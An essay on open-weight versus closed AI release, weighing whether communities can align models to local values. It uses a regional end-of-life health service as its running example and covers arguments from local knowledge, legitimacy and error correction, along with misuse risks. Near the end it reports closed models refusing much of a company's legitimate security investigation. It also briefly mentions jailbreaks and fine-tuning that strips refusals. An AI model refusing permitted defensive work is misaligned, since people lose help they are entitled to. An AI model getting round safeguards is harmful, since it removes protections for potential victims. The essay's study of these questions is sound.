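# Open and closed release of AI models: does openness let communities align AI to their own values?

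## What open and closed release mean, and what it would be to align AI locally

Developers of artificial intelligence (AI) release most models as either closed or open-weight. A language model, the kind of program behind a chatbot, consists mostly of a very large file of numbers, called weights, which the developer sets by training. Anyone who has the weights can run and change the model. The developer of a closed model keeps the weights, and customers can use the model only through a service run by the developer or a partner. If the model is open-weight, anyone can download the weights from the internet. A few developers also publish their code and enough information about their training data for others to study, modify and rebuild the system. Only this fuller release is open-source AI in the strict sense.

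People argue over this choice on grounds of competition, security and scientific openness, but it also involves values. Models answer questions about religion, politics, family life and death on which people disagree, and someone has to choose what a good answer looks like. Supporters of open release say that a community that has the weights can make that choice for itself. This is bottom-up alignment, where "alignment" means making AI behave as people want. Opponents reply that people who want a model for fraud, weapons or sexual deepfakes get the same freedom, and that a developer can no longer stop them after publishing the weights.

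Suppose a regional health service wants a model that patients and families can consult about end-of-life care, with answers that fit local customs and law. Families in the region expect to hear a prognosis together, doctors there speak plainly about stopping treatment, and the law on assisted dying differs from the law where the model's developer is based.

### How a model comes by its values

Values enter at four points, and the health service has a different degree of control at each.

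The developer first trains a program to predict text. *Apertus* (Hernández-Cano, Hägele and colleagues, 2025) describes this stage for a model that Swiss universities built in the open. They trained it on 15 trillion tokens (words or fragments of words) in 1,811 languages, using up to 4,096 processors. About 40 per cent of the text was not English. The result is a base model, which continues whatever text it receives. Its sentences about dying reflect whatever mix of medical leaflets, sermons and forum posts the developer collected. No health service will repeat that work, but one that has the weights can continue the same kind of training on local documents. It cannot remove the documents used in the earlier training.

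Post-training then turns the base model into an assistant, usually in two stages. In supervised fine-tuning, the developer trains the model to imitate the answers in a set of example conversations. In preference training, people or another model rank alternative answers, and the developer adjusts the model towards the better ones. *Value Drifts* (Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues, 2025) tested which stage does more to set values by putting 550 contested questions on 11 topics to small Llama and Qwen models at intervals during training. Another model sorted the answers into supporting, neutral and opposing.

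Supervised fine-tuning caused most of the change in the views the models expressed, and it did so early in training. Training a Llama model on WildChat, a collection of real conversations with an older chatbot, raised the probability of a neutral answer on immigration by 0.38, and that probability came close to its peak within the first 9 per cent of the training steps. Training the same base model on Alpaca, a set of machine-written instructions, changed the probability of a neutral answer by only 0.01 but raised that of a supportive answer by 0.15. The compilers of both collections wanted to teach models to follow instructions, not to hold a view on immigration.

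Preference training on two standard datasets changed much less, because the preferred and rejected answers in them differ mostly in style, though one method still raised support on climate questions by 0.27. When the researchers wrote pairs of answers that took opposite sides, one common method pushed the model strongly in the direction fine-tuning had already set, but only part of the way in the opposite direction. Their models had at most eight billion weights, and they did not study the base-model stage. Google DeepMind's *SFT drives Gemini's safety properties* gives a similar result for a large closed model, where most safety-related properties came from the first training and supervised fine-tuning together, though the paper does not extend the finding to other companies' models. These results suggest that the health service's clinicians could help most by writing example conversations.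 To train on them, the service needs either the weights or a developer willing to run the training.

System instructions are text that a service's operator places before every conversation. The Apertus team recommends a set that covers Swiss constitutional values, differences in regulation between jurisdictions and the Swiss spelling of German. Customers of closed models can usually write system instructions too, so the health service could set down its norms in an afternoon. But instructions work only within the limits set by post-training, and they may do little to change a refusal that the developer deliberately trained in.

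Finally, separate programs on the running service check questions and answers and block some of them. A filter against suicide content might block a daughter's question about how much morphine would be too much for her father. Filtering can also vary with language. Hernández-Cano and colleagues found that OpenAI's moderation tool did not flag a rowdy exchange in Portuguese, but gave the English translation a violence score 0.90 higher on a scale from 0 to 1.

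| | Closed model | Closed model with a fine-tuning service | Open-weight model | Open-source AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | Developer only | Developer; customers add data if the service allows it | Anyone can train further, without sight of the original data | Anyone can inspect data and code, train further or, with enough money, rebuild |
| Post-training | Developer only | Customers add examples within the developer's rules | Anyone can add to it or undo it | Anyone, with the original recipe as a starting point |
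| System instructions | Customers, within the developer's rules | Customers, within the developer's rules | Whoever runs the model | Whoever runs the model |
| Filters and monitoring | Developer | Developer | Whoever runs the model | Whoever runs the model |

Fine-tuning services blur the line between open and closed. Amazon's Nova Forge, for example, lets companies mix their own data into the closed Nova models early in training. Customers can reach Nova models only through Amazon's cloud, according to ABC Money's *Amazon launches Ergo, a 1.1 trillion-parameter open AI model* (2026), so Amazon keeps final control over every variant. In Google DeepMind's *Synthetic document finetuning for instilling positive traits*, researchers gave the closed Gemini 3 Flash a chosen set of traits through further training, and the traits held in situations unlike the training examples. The technique for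 giving a closed model local values therefore exists, but the developer has to agree to use it.

People who have a model's open weights also need the hardware to run it. Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind* reports that the weights of Kimi K3, a Chinese open-weight model, take up about 1.56 terabytes, and that the makers of one common program for running models call for at least eight of Nvidia's GB300 processors. Smaller models fit on one processor. A health service that rents a large open model from a hosting company is again subject to someone else's filters.

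The Apertus team took a national set of values through most of these steps. It wrote a Swiss AI Charter of 11 articles on matters such as preventing harm, building consensus and keeping humans in control. It gathered 72,698 controversial prompts, had several models write candidate answers, and had one of Alibaba's Qwen models score each answer from 1 to 9 on how well it followed the charter. Preference training then moved Apertus towards the answers that scored well. Results from Bhatia and colleagues indicate that the success of such training depends on how much the competing answers differ in values, not just in polish.

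The team also surveyed 163 Swiss residents. Of those who took a side, 97.3 per cent on average agreed that chatbots should follow the principles. But the team surveyed residents only after drafting the charter, and surveyed nobody abroad, so the survey cannot show whether the principles reflect distinctly Swiss values or values that most people anywhere would accept.

The health service would still want changes. Article 6 steers the model away from advising on specific cases and towards recommending a qualified professional. That is sound for a general chatbot but doesn't help when a qualified professional is running it. Because the team published the weights, training code and post-training data under permissive licences, the service could rewrite the article and repeat the training.

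### Degrees of release

Solaiman (2023) introduced the idea of a release spectrum in *The Gradient of Generative AI Release*, which distinguishes six levels of access. Nobody outside the company can use a fully closed system, such as DeepMind's Gopher. In a staged release, the developer widens access over time. OpenAI released GPT-2 in four sizes over nine months while it and outside partners studied the risks. Hosted access lets people use a system through a website or app, as with ChatGPT. Access through an API, which lets other people's software connect to the system, permits more, sometimes including fine-tuning. The last two levels are downloadable systems and fully open ones such as BLOOM, a multilingual model that more than a thousand researchers developed in public. The more open a system is, the more easily outsiders can audit it and the less its developer can control it. Staged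 release doesn't quite fit the series, because it is a timetable that can lead to any of the other levels.

In everyday use, "open" covers both downloadable and fully open systems. The Open Source Initiative, which maintains the standard definition of open-source software, reserves "open source" for a narrower group. Version 1.0 of its definition for AI requires that users be free to use a system for any purpose without asking permission, study it, modify it, and share it with or without changes. The developer must publish the weights, the complete code for training and running the system, and enough information about the data for a skilled person to build a substantially equivalent system. The developer may withhold raw data that it cannot share, but must describe all the data and list where others can get any that is obtainable.

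Hardly any prominent model meets the definition. Mozilla, the non-profit behind the Firefox browser, counted 16 notable open releases in September 2026, and none came with the data recipe that the definition requires, according to Tom's Hardware. Solaiman lists intellectual property, consent, privacy, competition and fear of misuse as reasons to withhold it, and Hernández-Cano and colleagues mention allegations that many open-weight models contain large amounts of illegally used material. Some licences also conflict with the freedom to use and share a model for any purpose. Amazon's open-weight model Ergo, released in December 2026, comes with an acceptable use policy, according to Business Standard's *Amazon Ergo enters open-weight AI race with 1.1-trillion-parameter model*, and ABC Money reports that its licence restricts resale by companies with more than $20 million in annual revenue.

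The health service can fine-tune an open-weight model without its training data, so not having the data matters less than one might expect. But it cannot check which texts on dying the model was trained on, and that is a real loss if someone has to find out why the model gave an odd answer.

### Weights that anyone can change and nobody can recall

The dispute arises partly because anyone who has a model's published weights can alter the model. Solaiman wrote in 2023 that downloads support research but make misuse harder to track and safety controls easier for users to weaken or disable. The health service would use fine-tuning to teach a model how local families speak about death, but someone else can use it to remove a model's refusals.

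The other is that a developer can release a closed model's weights at any time but can't fully undo the release. The operator of a hosted service can close an account, correct a fault for every user at once or withdraw the model. Once people have downloaded the weights, copies are on computers the developer does not control. The developer can delete its download page, and a court may punish someone who breaks the licence, but neither removes the copies. Limiting downloads to approved people only partly protects the weights, because any of those people can pass the file on. Stability AI first offered its image generator Stable Diffusion as a hosted model in 2022, and the weights leaked 12 days later.

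No company can retire or retrain the model that the health service's staff rely on, but the service has to find faults and install corrections itself, because no company will repair the model remotely.

### Three ways for a model to serve people who disagree

Pluralistic alignment means trying to make AI serve people with different values. *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* (Sorensen, Moore and colleagues, 2024) gives three definitions of it that engineers can test.

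A model is Overton-pluralistic if its response to a question covers all the reasonable answers. An answer counts as reasonable if the evidence for it is suggestive but inconclusive, or if large parts of the population would agree with it. The name comes from the Overton window, a political science term for the range of ideas the public finds acceptable at a given time. Asked whether an elderly man should keep his feeding tube, such a model would set out the case for continuing, for a trial period and for stopping. Someone still has to decide which answers are reasonable, and deciding badly means weak views are presented as equal to sound ones.

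Steerable pluralism means that the model takes on a requested viewpoint. It receives a question x and an attribute a, such as a culture, a school of thought or a particular value, and its response M(x, a) must be consistent with a. This is what the health service asked for, if a stands for its written norms. *Whose Alignment?* (2026) includes under this term organisations that want a model to apply their own policies. It found experimentally that, in one field of decisions, models that differed greatly in how far they followed an organisation's way of deciding still reached similar accuracy in their answers. A service that checked only answers could therefore miss a model that was applying other values. Sorensen and colleagues also warn that a broadly worded attribute can reduce a varied group to a stereotype.

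Under distributional pluralism, a model should give each answer to a question as often as a chosen population would. If 70 per cent of the region's residents would stop a treatment and 30 per cent would continue it, the model's answers would split in the same proportion. This suits a researcher piloting a survey, but a family deciding about treatment would get an answer picked at random. Sorensen and colleagues accept that such randomness is unsuitable where a model's behaviour needs tight control.

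All three definitions describe a single model or system, but bottom-up alignment with open weights usually means many derivatives (models made by modifying another model), each of which may be quite narrow. *Overton Pluralistic Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models* (2026) describes an earlier design that falls in between, Modular Pluralism, which joins a general model to several community-specific ones.

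A closed model that anyone could steer would give communities much of what the supporters of openness want, but not control over the limits. Sorensen and colleagues want models that people can align to many attributes "within an acceptable range", and the developer of a closed model sets that range.

### Who releases what in late 2026

The leading US models are closed. OpenAI and Anthropic sell access to theirs. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) ranked Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 first among publicly available models on 3 December 2026. The best open-weight model in that comparison, Kimi K3.1 Pro from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, was roughly three months behind. The Decoder's *China captured the global lead in open-weight AI development during 2025* summarises a Stanford University analysis which found that Chinese developers took the lead in open-weight models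 that year. Khaleej Times' *Amazon joins frontier AI race with surprise launch* (2026) describes the field as still dominated by Chinese companies. Amazon's Ergo is now the strongest US open-weight model.

A community looking for a strong model to adapt will therefore often start from one a Chinese company trained, and it inherits whatever values that model already has. Even the Swiss team used a Chinese model to judge adherence to Swiss principles.

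### Four questions

Whether openness lets communities align AI to their own values depends on four questions, and answering one does not settle the others.

1. Do values differ enough between communities to matter? If people in most regions want much the same from a model that talks about dying, one well-made set of rules could serve them all.
2. Can communities adapt open models to their values? They need skill, data and machines, and the change has to hold in conversations unlike the ones they trained on.
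3. Do people in fact adapt them so? Health services may have the freedom and leave it unused, while others download the same weights to make a better coding tool or a companion without refusals.
4. What harm comes with the same freedom? The relevant quantity is marginal risk, the harm that a release adds beyond what people could already do with closed models, older open models or other tools. It may fall heavily on a few identifiable victims while the benefits spread thinly over many users.

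## Arguments for letting communities align models themselves

People who want communities to decide how AI behaves mainly argue that communities know their own norms better than a distant developer does, that a few companies have no right to choose values for billions of people, and that mistakes surface sooner when many groups try different rules. These arguments support local control over a model's behaviour, but they support open release only if local control requires the weights.

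### The argument from local knowledge

1. How a model should behave depends on the setting: who is asking, in what role, and what people there expect.
2. People in the setting know those expectations, which keep changing, and no central team can learn them all.
3. So people in each setting should have a large say in how the model behaves there.

Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2025) give the fullest version of the argument in *Societal and technological progress*. Most of them work at Google DeepMind, though the views are their own. They reject what they call the Axiom of Rational Convergence, the assumption that rational people with enough time and information would end up agreeing on one ethics. If it were true, a developer could try to work out the right answers and build them in. Leibo and colleagues regard the assumption as optional, like the axiom about parallel lines in geometry,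 and they think the evidence counts against it, because many disagreements persist despite education, information and time to think. They want developers to treat disagreement as permanent and ask how people can live together despite it.

They add that people can't easily tell which of their own rules are local. Neighbours may show the same disapproval to someone who breaks a vital rule and someone who breaks a silly one, so a child learns both rules in the same way. Engineers have this trouble too, and may write their own society's customs into a model, believing that everyone shares them.

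A mildly offensive joke may be fine from a program that helps comedians write but unacceptable from one that handles technical support. A developer who doesn't know whether the user is in a quiet library or a busy casino will make the model bland enough for the library. Leibo and colleagues think a more capable model would not solve this, because a single system used everywhere would still have to suit the setting with the strictest norms.

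That last step is the weak one. They also describe the missing context as partly a data problem. If it is, a service can tell a general model that it is writing for a comedian, and the model can apply looser restrictions. Someone local still has to supply the norms and keep them up to date, but each setting doesn't necessarily need its own model.

Varshney (2024), in *Decolonial AI Alignment*, finds an older form of the idea in Hindu ethics, which distinguishes duties everyone shares, such as telling the truth, from duties that depend on a person's role and relationships. On this view, a doctor can believe in honesty and still lie to a patient to spare them a shock. In many countries, this would break professional rules. A health service that wants a model to talk about dying needs to ask its clinicians and patients which view its region holds.

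Audrey Tang, Taiwan's cyber ambassador and former digital minister, reaches a similar conclusion from the history of social media in AI Frontiers' *AI Alignment Cannot Be Top-Down* (2025). In the 2010s, platforms wrote global rules and enforced them centrally, and Facebook's systems failed to stop military disinformation that fuelled attacks on the Rohingya in Myanmar. Tang prefers X's Community Notes, where volunteers write corrections and the platform displays those rated helpful by people with differing views. The Myanmar case shows what a company can miss when it lacks local knowledge. But Community Notes is run by one platform, which uses the same method to choose all the notes. It therefore supports the claim that a central system can take in local knowledge more than the claim that communities need their own systems.

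### The argument from legitimacy

A company could know exactly what people in a region want and still have no right to decide for them.

1. Whoever sets a model's values influences what its users read and believe.
2. A few companies now set those values for billions of people who never authorised them to.
3. Nobody should have that much influence without the consent of the people subject to it.
4. So the power to set values should pass to the communities concerned.

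Peter and Devlin (2025), in *Decentralising LLM Alignment*, base their case on the French philosopher Michel Foucault, who held that powerful institutions produce knowledge that makes their power seem normal. A model learns from text containing many views, and in post-training the developer chooses which of them the model will repeat and which it will suppress. OpenAI's researchers acknowledged that they had aligned an early model to the preferences of a specific group, which included their labellers and themselves, and Anthropic has acknowledged that developers have an "outsized role" in choosing principles. Peter (2025), in *How LLM Alignment Can Help Counteract Big Tech's Centralization of Power*, compares this control with the licensing of printing presses in England, which gave a London guild a near-monopoly for almost two centuries.

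Consulting the public does not satisfy these critics. Anthropic once asked about 1,000 Americans what principles a model should follow. The public's list overlapped little with the company's own, and Peter and Devlin report that Anthropic adopted only one of the public's principles in its later models. Laukkonen, Krier and colleagues (2026) report in *Positive Alignment* that OpenAI surveyed more than a thousand people worldwide and changed parts of its published rules as a result, but rejected some proposals as too risky, including one for custom political content. Both companies may have had good reasons, but the critics object to the companies making the decision.

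Varshney puts the complaint in colonial terms and calls the providers of closed models "metropoles", after the states that ruled colonies. Their stated values of helpfulness, harmlessness and honesty sound unobjectionable, but they leave open who receives the help and whose idea of harm applies. Varshney considers the customisation that these companies offer superficial. Customers can vary a model inside the provider's moral framework, while the provider withholds the kind of further training that could undo the framework. (Varshney works for IBM, a member of the AI Alliance, a group that promotes open models.)

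Varshney sets four requirements for a better arrangement:

- Application developers can tune the model to their users' norms and to local law.
- The values come from the community in which the model will work.
- The community can express them in forms other than commands, for instance as stories.
- The methods are cheap enough for the community to use.

Varshney explains the requirement about cost with a story from the Mahābhārata, the Sanskrit epic. A royal archery teacher refuses to teach Ekalavya, a boy from a tribal people, who then teaches himself to be the best archer in the world. The teacher demands the boy's right thumb as his fee, and Ekalavya can no longer use what he has learned. Similarly, a community would get little use from weights that it can download but can't afford to train.

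Varshney recommends low-rank adaptation, or LoRA. Ordinary fine-tuning adjusts all of a model's weights. LoRA leaves the original block of weights, W, unchanged and trains two thin blocks, B and A, whose product is added to W. If W has 4,000 rows and 4,000 columns, it contains 16 million numbers. If B has 4,000 rows and 8 columns, and A has 8 rows and 4,000 columns, training sets only 64,000 numbers, or 0.4 per cent as many. A community can keep its changes in a small file and apply them to a base model that others also use. Peter and Devlin imagine communities that own such files and license them to video game studios, so that characters who represent a community speak in a way its members accept. If the members disliked a game's story, they could withdraw the licence.

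Jacaranda Health, which works in East Africa, trained Meta's Llama 2 further on 322 million tokens of Kiswahili and then taught it to answer questions about health care, farming and other local matters. Because Jacaranda had the model's weights, it didn't have to ask for permission, which a closed provider could have refused. But the example concerns language and subject knowledge more than values.

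The last step of the legitimacy argument is weak. Even if companies have no standing to set values, whoever downloads the weights may have none either. A programmer who retrains a model for a region of a million people has no more authority over them than the developer had, unless those people have granted it. An elected government that regulates a closed developer might have a better claim than either. Publishing weights is also a decision that one company makes for everyone, including people who will bear the risks.

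Peter and Devlin don't favour local control for every use. For a chatbot that informs voters before an election, they worry that separate models for each political party would create echo chambers. They would have a state or a trusted third party oversee a single system that political parties and citizens help design. They accept that a central authority may have to settle disputes that participants cannot.

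### The argument from error correction

1. Any set of rules for a model contains mistakes, and some of them appear only in use.
2. If everyone uses one system, a mistake reaches everyone, and people have nothing to compare the system with.
3. If many groups run different systems, people can compare the results, abandon what fails and copy what works.
4. So having many systems exposes and limits mistakes that a single system would hide.

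Laukkonen and colleagues, who include employees of Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic writing in a personal capacity, contrast two regimes. In the centralised regime, a developer builds a single set of values into a model before anybody adapts it, and all later versions carry those values. In the polycentric regime, several institutions shape several base models and organisations closer to the users then adapt them for particular communities, so many overlapping bodies make rules and none of them decides everything. They favour the polycentric regime partly because individuals often misjudge what will improve their lives and cultures revise their values, so a framework that treats what is good for people as settled will become oppressive as circumstances change.

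Some advocates of community alignment explain why fixed values are dangerous more fully than they explain how mistakes would be discovered. Cosmos Institute's *The Philosophical Roots of Decentralized AI* describes a mechanism in which users, developers and money leave approaches that fail and move to ones that succeed, which others then copy. The political economist Elinor Ostrom made a similar argument about climate policy. As Alex Chalmers recounts in Cosmos Institute's *When Decentralization Fails*, she wanted cities, regions and nations to cut emissions in parallel so that they would try different methods and learn from the results. She also thought that waiting for one global agreement put everyone at greater risk.

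Comparing systems exposes a mistake only if at least one of them doesn't make it. Suppose each of five systems answers a certain kind of question badly 10 per cent of the time. If their failures are independent, all five fail together on one question in 100,000 (0.1⁵). Now suppose all five derive from one base model, and a flaw in it causes bad answers to 8 per cent of the questions. All five then fail together at least 8 per cent of the time, and a user who compares them notices nothing wrong. Open weights make derivatives cheap to produce, but the error-correction argument also depends on having a variety of base models.

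Many of the strongest models available for communities to adapt are Chinese. Laukkonen and colleagues use China as their example of central control, since its law requires generative AI to follow the Communist Party's core socialist values. Communities that adapt Chinese models may therefore be building a polycentric system on models developed under central control.

There is also a tension between this argument and the one from local knowledge. If communities disagree permanently about what is right, a difference between their models doesn't show that either community has made a mistake. They can still learn from each other about means. For example, two health services may disagree about how frankly to discuss death, but both will count it as a failure if a family misunderstands a dose of morphine. When communities disagree about ends, having many systems lets people live under different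 rules but can't correct anyone's views.

### What local rules gain, and what outsiders can lose

A small example shows how much local control could be worth. In community A, 80 per cent of the 700 people want their AI models to follow some rule X. In community B, 20 per cent of the 300 people want this.

| | Satisfied in A | Satisfied in B | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rule X in both | 560 | 60 | 620 |
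| Rule X in neither | 140 | 240 | 380 |
| Each follows its own majority | 560 | 240 | 800 |

The best shared rule satisfies 620 people, while local rules satisfy 800. The gain of 180 comes entirely from B, where 240 people get what they want and 60 lose what they had. In general, if B has n people and a share q of them, below one half, want the shared rule, the gain from local rules is n(1 − 2q). It would fall to 30 if 45 per cent of B wanted the shared rule, and to zero if half did. The knowledge argument therefore has little force where communities mostly agree and becomes stronger the more they differ.

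The economist Wallace Oates set out a general decentralisation theorem in *Fiscal Federalism* (1972). According to the theorem, when either a local or a national government could provide a service, local provision that matches local wishes is at least as efficient as uniform national provision if two conditions hold. The service must cost the same whoever provides it, and it must affect only the people who live in the area. Adapting and running several AI models usually costs more than running one, though methods such as LoRA narrow the gap. It is much harder to ensure that a community's model affects only that community.

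Suppose rule X forbids a model to imitate the voices of real people. Most residents of B enjoy satire, so B drops the rule, and a few residents then use cloned voices to defraud people in A. If each victim cancels out one satisfied person, 180 victims, about a quarter of A's population, would erase the gain of 180. But losing one's savings is much worse than living under a rule one dislikes. If there are h victims and the harm to each is w times worse, the net gain is 180 − hw. The gain disappears with 18 victims if w is 10, and with one victim if w is 180. The table doesn't show this because it counts satisfied people, which weights every preference equally.

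Leibo and colleagues accept that a group's norms often affect outsiders. Their examples include a religious baker who refuses to make a cake for a same-sex wedding and environmental groups that lobby for laws binding on everyone. Leibo and colleagues rely on courts, legislatures, negotiation and habits of compromise to manage such conflicts. Those institutions work best when people know whom they are dealing with. A court can hear a complaint against a health service that uses an open model, but it will struggle to act against an anonymous person who downloaded the same weights.

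Open release also widens the group of possible victims. A developer can't publish weights for B alone, so the sum has to include the marginal risk from everyone who downloads them. It should also include the gains of every other community that uses the weights well, and there is no general proof of whether the gains exceed the risks.

### Whether communities need the weights

Oates compared local provision with uniform central provision. A central provider that lets A and B each choose a rule also satisfies 800 people. Economists usually justify assuming uniformity by pointing out that a central government lacks local information or is politically unable to treat regions differently. Neither reason clearly applies to a company that can let its customers write their own instructions.

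| Premise | Adaptable closed model | Public specification or citizens' assembly | What downloadable weights add |
|---|---|---|---|
| Local people know the norms | Enough, if customers can add instructions and training examples | An assembly can gather norms and a specification can record them | Training on private records that never leave the building |
| Norms keep changing | Enough, while the developer allows updates | Enough, with regular revision | Retraining on the community's own schedule |
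| Companies have no standing to set values | Not enough, because the company sets the limits | Enough only if the company has to obey | The power to overrule the developer |
| Many systems expose mistakes | Partly, though all versions share one base | Outsiders can test a model against its published rules | Many more people can inspect and alter the model |

Most of Tang's proposals in AI Frontiers belong in the two middle columns. Tang wants developers to publish their rules in numbered versions, and models to cite the clause behind an answer. Governments would require services to let users take their data elsewhere, as Utah has done for social media, and would buy systems that outsiders can audit. Representative bodies of citizens would oversee the results, much as a citizens' assembly helped Taiwan decide what to do about scam advertisements. Tang also wants assistants tuned to a community's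 history, dialect and norms, with training that rewards answers that people with opposing views find reasonable. A community might well build such an assistant from open weights, but it could also use a closed model with a good fine-tuning service. Tang discusses open models in only one sentence, conceding that they can make malicious use easier and suggesting that citizen-led checks can compensate.

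Leibo and colleagues likewise describe something closer to an adaptable closed model. In their design, the provider of the base model maintains fundamental safety guardrails while others adapt the model's behaviour to each setting. No provider can maintain guardrails on copies that other people are free to retrain. However, one of their requirements favours running models locally. A model needs a good deal of information about people's circumstances to behave appropriately, and much of it is private. Leibo and colleagues suggest processing this information on people's own devices, which is easier with weights that anyone can install.

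Laukkonen and colleagues lean further towards openness. They expect most experiments to use open-weight models, which range from lightly tuned to heavily shaped. They think closed models will need better means of adaptation to avoid imposing one default everywhere. Yet several of the tools they describe would work with either kind. A parent might buy a set of norms for home schooling from an education charity and apply it to a general model. CoPE, a model with nine billion weights, applies whatever content policy its user writes, and a community could use it in place of a developer's filter if the developer allowed it.

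That proviso is the best reason for wanting the weights. The developer of a closed model can refuse a change, raise its prices or withdraw the model. Laukkonen and colleagues want groups to be able to "fork and exit", which means taking a copy of a system, changing it and leaving. A dissatisfied customer of a closed service can leave for a competitor but can't take the model along. Because the legitimacy argument calls for communities to have the power to overrule the developer, it supports open weights more strongly than the other two arguments, which mostly call for communities to be heard.

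A community could have even this power without public weights. A developer could give the weights to the health service alone, under contract, and accept the risk of a leak. A legislature could require the developer to carry out what a citizens' assembly decides. Supporters of open release can answer that small communities rarely get such contracts and have no influence over a legislature in another country. The case for public weights is strongest for groups with too little money or political power to bargain.

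### Who speaks for a community

A community that no longer has to follow a distant company's values may use that freedom to oppress its own members. In the example, 60 people in B had a rule they wanted until B's majority dropped it. If the rule kept the model from insulting them, the majority took away a protection as well as overruling their preference.

Varshney takes up this objection because it applies to the tradition the proposal draws on. Critics point to the oppression in Hindu society of tribal peoples and of Dalits, the groups below the traditional caste hierarchy. Hindu nationalists have also used the language of decolonisation to justify vigilantism and legislation against Muslims. Varshney answers that the nationalists pervert both decolonial theory and a tradition that welcomes argument, and cites a defender of the tradition who thinks it can be separated from caste. This may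 be a fair defence of Hindu ethics, but it does not help a minority whose neighbours read the tradition differently and control the model.

Peter and Devlin's more practical answer is to let dissenters break away. If some bankers dislike how the banking community has trained its video game characters, they can form a group called "bankers for Bitcoin" and train their own. This works when groups can easily use separate models, but a patient who disagrees with the only health service in the region can't form another one.

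Chalmers, in the Cosmos Institute essay on failed decentralisation, draws on Alexis de Tocqueville, the nineteenth-century French writer on American democracy, who saw that a community can be decentralised and still unfree because neighbours press one another to conform. In his account, belonging to many associations with limited powers protects people, because they can appeal from one to another. The patient would then need a medical council, a court or a national regulator able to overrule the health service. This arrangement would be fully polycentric, and it would give the local community less than complete control of its model.

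It is also unclear who counts as the community. Chalmers observes that the people who come to participatory design meetings tend to be activists, academics and professionals, and he knows of no mechanism in the proposals to stop an organised minority from taking over. Schneider, in *Constitutional agents for online governance*, uses the phrase "implicit feudalism" to describe how people online tolerate centralised and barely accountable rule, from large platforms to small group chats. With open weights, whoever owns the server may be the person in charge.

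Laukkonen and colleagues suggest choosing participants by lot, which makes it harder for the most eager people to dominate. They would also use these assemblies to set out disagreements and produce several versions of a model, rather than seek a single majority view as other schemes do. Both ideas help with the problem of who turns up. But someone still has to decide who belongs to the population before lots are drawn, and the server's owner can ignore the result unless a contract or law prevents it.

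### Shared limits and dependence on large firms

Chalmers does not want to leave everything to communities. He bases his approach on Ostrom's work on people who successfully managed shared fisheries, forests and water, often for centuries. In eastern Spain, local farmers' associations divide the water within each canal. A higher tribunal, which settles disputes between communities, has met at Valencia's cathedral every Thursday for at least five hundred years. Ostrom called such layered arrangements "nested enterprises". In *The concentration of power in AI labs*, Belshaw calls Chalmers's position "bounded decentralisation".

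Applied to AI, this would let oncologists govern the use of models in cancer medicine, since they learn what works by treating patients. States would handle a few larger matters, such as the security of the most advanced models' weights and thresholds for dangerous capabilities. A reader commented on the essay that experts also have jobs to protect, and may call a technology unsafe because it threatens to replace them.

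Laukkonen and colleagues make a similar distinction. They think work to prevent harm can proceed under some central direction, but no central body can define a good life for everyone. This suggests setting common limits on grave harm and letting communities decide the rest. People will disagree about where to set those limits, as OpenAI and the people it surveyed did over political content. Varshney rejects much of the case for common limits and considers it paternalistic to claim that less controlled models are too dangerous. But a limit that protects people outside a community isn't paternalistic, because it doesn't restrict the community's members for their own good.

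Open weights make shared limits harder to maintain because anyone can copy a model to another country. The farmers around Valencia, by contrast, can't move their canals out of the tribunal's reach. A government can set conditions on a model's first release, but it can't rely on the developer to enforce them afterwards.

The last objection is that open weights leave communities dependent on the companies they hoped to escape. David Gray Widder, Meredith Whittaker and Sarah Myers West made this case in *Why 'open' AI systems are actually closed, and why this matters* (*Nature*, 2024). They accept that openness can let outsiders inspect, reuse and extend a system, but they argue that it does not by itself loosen large companies' hold on the data, labour and computing power behind AI. Peter concedes part of this. Local alignment comes after pre-training, which has already shaped much of what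 a model produces, and serving a large audience takes expensive infrastructure.

Chalmers compares the difficulty to Karl Marx's criticism of the anarchist Pierre-Joseph Proudhon, that changing who owns production cannot decentralise it if the process itself requires centralisation. He also doubts that small community models could replace large ones, which may produce public goods such as AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's system for predicting protein shapes. He would leave production with the large developers and have many institutions pressure them. A medical licensing body could refuse to certify practices that use unsafe tools, insurers could charge more to doctors who ignore professional norms, and public buyers could reject systems that fall short of a standard. These measures would work on closed models as well as open ones.

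Defenders of open weights can reply that partial independence is still worth having, since no company can withdraw the copy that a health service already runs. The service will still depend on others for the chips to run it, and on a large developer when it wants a better model.

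## Arguments for keeping powerful models closed, and the replies

A health service that runs its own copy of a model doesn't have to fear that the developer will withdraw it. Neither does someone who uses a copy for fraud or to design a weapon. The usual case for closed release concerns only models that could do serious harm, and it runs as follows:

1. Some models can help people do serious harm, and nobody yet knows how to train a model to refuse in a way that others can't undo.
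2. A developer that keeps the weights can look for harmful use and stop it, but loses this ability once it publishes them.
3. Several developers can build such models, and a misjudgement by any one of them puts the weights in everyone's hands.
4. The people who suffer the harm never agreed to the risk, and the people who benefit don't compensate them.
5. In some fields, attackers can use a new capability faster than defenders can prepare for it.
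6. So developers should keep such models closed, at least until defences are ready.

### What a developer can do while it keeps the weights

If someone uses a closed model over several days to write malicious software, the provider's automated filters may flag the requests, and its staff can then close the account. According to the UK AI Security Institute's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, a developer that releases a model's weights permanently loses several options, including such monitoring, improving safeguards and withdrawing the model.

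Even poor monitoring helps if an attack takes many requests. Suppose a provider catches 30 per cent of harmful requests, each independently. Someone who needs ten of them has about a 3 per cent chance (0.7¹⁰) of getting them all through unnoticed. An attacker who is caught can open another account and try again, so the real odds of success are higher, but each attempt takes time and may leave traces. The provider can't monitor someone who runs their own copy of the weights.

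Some oversight is still possible after a model's open release. Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, point out that companies which host open models know which models their customers are running, so a developer may be able to arrange some monitoring with these companies. Many users of the largest models will need such a host because they can't afford the hardware. But an attacker can avoid this monitoring by renting ordinary cloud computers and installing the model there.

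Supporters of open release reply that closed models are less secure than this account suggests. David Siegel of the investment firm Two Sigma, writing in Fortune (2026), concedes that releasing a model hands over a capability that a research paper would only describe. But he notes that closed models leak and that users "jailbreak" them, or trick them into ignoring their safeguards. Closed providers get repeated chances to notice and correct misuse, but they also have to tell attackers from defenders. Someone who asks a model to find flaws in a program may want to break into it or repair it, and the requests can look the same, so a cautious provider will block some defenders. Brookings recounts that when Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models, investigated an intrusion in July 2026, Anthropic's closed models refused much of the work.

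### Why one release is enough

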